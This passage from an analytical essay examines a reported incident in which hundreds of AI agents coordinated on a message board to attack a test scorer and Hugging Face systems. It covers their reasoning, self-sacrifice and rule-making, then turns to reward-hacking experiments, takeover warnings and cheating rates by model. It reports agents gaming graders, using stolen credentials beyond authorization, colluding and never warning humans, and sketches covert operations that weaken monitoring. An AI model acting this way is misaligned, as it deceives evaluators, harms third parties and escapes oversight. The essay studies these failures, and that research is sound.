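Some agents also compared their options much as Good recommended. One cancelled a risky experiment it had prepared to run when it submitted its answer, because it estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and had perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of spoiling its result. If the agent expected a 95 per cent chance of passing without the experiment, running it would have lowered that chance to 80 per cent at best.

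The table shows why 100 agents joined the attack, judging by their written reasoning. They all joined in the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
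| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Two thirds of the agents wanted resources that would be useful for almost any purpose, as instrumental convergence predicts. But many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting.

These counts are rough. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and did not check this table in detail. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the incident. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated those agents were.

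### A check that did not exist

OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared. Any of them could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag they had worked out on the first night, so most of their later effort was unnecessary.

The belief was reasonable at first. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and their instructions said that other approaches would fail. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, a rational agent can be wrong. But PHASEONE10841 passed the belief on to its successor as settled fact, and hundreds of agents planned around it. They had trouble testing it because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it never learned its score. Some agents sent the others a little information about the scorer after submitting, but the group still did not discover that the check was missing.

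The agents were better at correcting one another when evidence was easy to get. Their computers sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. That theory lost support when other agents reported restarts with little memory in use. When one agent wrongly predicted the time of the next restart, others soon pointed out the error. Reasoning together helped here, as we would expect from the practice claim, but it could not correct a mistake when nobody had new evidence about it.

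The false belief also made the agents behave like Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. They had the right answers within hours but spent days acquiring more access and information because they weren't sure how the scorer would judge them.

### Sacrifices, promises and rules

Agents that had seen a flag before earning it called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would now fail them whatever they did. Their own runs therefore seemed nearly worthless, which other agents used as an argument. Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent tried them, so a few long-running agents looked for volunteers with little budget left.

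One agent promised to try such an experiment, then asked for a two-hour delay. Another reminded it of its promise, told it that it was poisoned anyway, and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent noted that its gut was against going ahead but that "continuity and fairness says go", and decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. An agent with a very large budget left was also persuadable, concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

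That conclusion follows from its premises, but the premise about its own prospects was false. It could have passed by submitting its flag.

The agents also made rules for sharing equipment. One agent could own a piece of work, and others could call for a "HOLD" or a "VETO". In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file because only the owner was supposed to do so. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent invited objections to a risky plan and went ahead after about 40 seconds.

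Customs spread in much the same way. Two agents separately thought of a personal mailbox, and others copied the second. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, in which agents use what the group discovered but work only on their own tasks. An economist might have expected some agents to do this. Agents did prefer work that would also help themselves.

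### The agents that objected

The agents often recognised that OpenAI had not authorised the attack. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Even so, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take any part because it judged the attack malicious. Another went on using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for consent to email a researcher for access to some data. An agent working on the attack vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent obeyed. Most of these agents applied their scruples to particular steps rather than to the attack as a whole.

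Wijk and colleagues also searched the records of about 1,300 agents for any attempt to warn a human. They found that three to six agents considered it and none did it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to report, and others raised the matter on the message board instead. The agents rarely mentioned people at all, so most of them probably kept silent because reporting did not occur to them. A machine calculating how to protect its plan might instead stay silent so that nobody would interfere.

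The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence of how a typical agent would behave. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues studied only those that had used the message board. Many of those agents had been looking for a way to cheat when they found the board.

### Group calculation, human manners or training

The sacrifices would be rational if every agent wanted as many agents as possible to pass. Suppose an agent has a 30 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but has a 1 per cent chance of finding a cheat that lets 200 others pass who would otherwise fail. By running the experiment, the agent loses an expected 0.3 passes and gains the others an expected 0.01 × 200 = 2 passes. It would run the experiment if it valued every pass equally, but not if it valued only its own.

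But OpenAI had told each agent to solve its own task and had given them no group goal. Bostrom allows that an agent may let one copy of itself end if copies with the same goal carry on, but these copies had different tasks, and one agent passing its task didn't help another pass. We also risk choosing the goal to fit the behaviour, which would make even Shah's twitching robot rational. The agents' hesitation suggests that they cared about both their own results and the group's, and had no settled way to weigh them against each other.

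A more natural explanation of the promises, thanks and appeals to fairness is that the agents learned them from human writing. If a language model learns its characters from text, as Marks and colleagues think, an agent that finds hundreds of other agents may act like a keen new member of a team. One agent reacted with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strongly other agents can influence a model. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone, 7 per cent did so anyway. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. With one cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did so after an honest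 agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning.

Seeing a cheat also shows an agent how to cheat, which could explain part of the effect without any social influence. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected. But the cheat's source made some difference, since all 84 agents copied a cheat shown as a teammate's work, compared with 72 of 84 when the same cheat was shown as their own earlier attempt.

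Training best explains why the agents focused so much on the scorer. Developers reward models for passing tests, which can teach a model to look for whatever makes a test pass. In another of Vaid's experiments, where no agent had a cheat to copy, Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they worked in teams and their instructions left this out.

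The OpenAI agents' worries also match what they probably learned in training. They feared that the scorer would read their actions but seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning, where many spelled out their plans to cheat. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning, in which case training would not have penalized such plans.

Training on individual scores would not by itself teach an agent to give up its own score for others. Training in teams might, and one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI has also said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so Wijk and colleagues could not say how much came from rewards for teamwork and how much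 from human text. Researchers could find out by training the same model with and without such rewards and then giving each version a message board.

### Cotra and Christiano on takeover

Soon after the report came out, Cotra, one of the three investigators, said she personally felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier. Those typically involved a single agent that altered a test or looked up an answer. She expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control of the company, at a time when governments depended on its systems.

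Some readers asked how agents could take over so soon, since robots and weapons seemed out of their reach. But Cotra's six months referred to the hidden operation, not the takeover. Another reader doubted that "rogue" was the right word for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task and found it useful to communicate and deceive the evaluator. That describes the motive fairly, but the same kind of motive makes Omohundro's chess robot dangerous.

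"Halfway" is also hard to judge without knowing what the second half requires. The agents researched ways to mislead an automated scorer but rarely thought about deceiving people. Cotra grants that they were not trying hard to hide, but thinks they easily could have if they had worried about human investigators. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, so this can't be settled from their report.

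Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a broader warning in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his first lecture by calling the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. He put the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

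His concern, as reported by Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The July agents gamed their grading on a large scale. Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

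This warning applies even to models that are less rational than the machines of fiction. Models that had learned to seek high scores could cooperate against their developers despite having inconsistent preferences and many false beliefs. The incident is good evidence that such cooperation can happen, but weaker evidence about takeover, because the agents' stated aims mostly concerned the test.

### Intelligence or training?

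If cheating came with intelligence, the most capable models would cheat most. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model attempts 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

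The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
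| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, even though it is capable of breaking into computers. The hardest hacking test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a simulated company network with no deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports on the two models that solved it. A highly capable model therefore doesn't have to cheat often.

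Capability might reduce cheating, because a model that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat. Gray Swan's figures alone cannot separate this effect from the effect of training. Vaid's experiments help, because no model could pass the faulty test honestly. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always cheated. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain the contrast. Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the contrast does not reflect a fixed difference between the two companies.

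The kind of task also matters. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it. Gray Swan's ordinary tasks may give a model much less reason to cheat than the impossible ones in ExploitGym. They also don't include a message board where hundreds of other agents are already cheating. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat was enough to make a model that rarely cheated alone cheat nearly every time.
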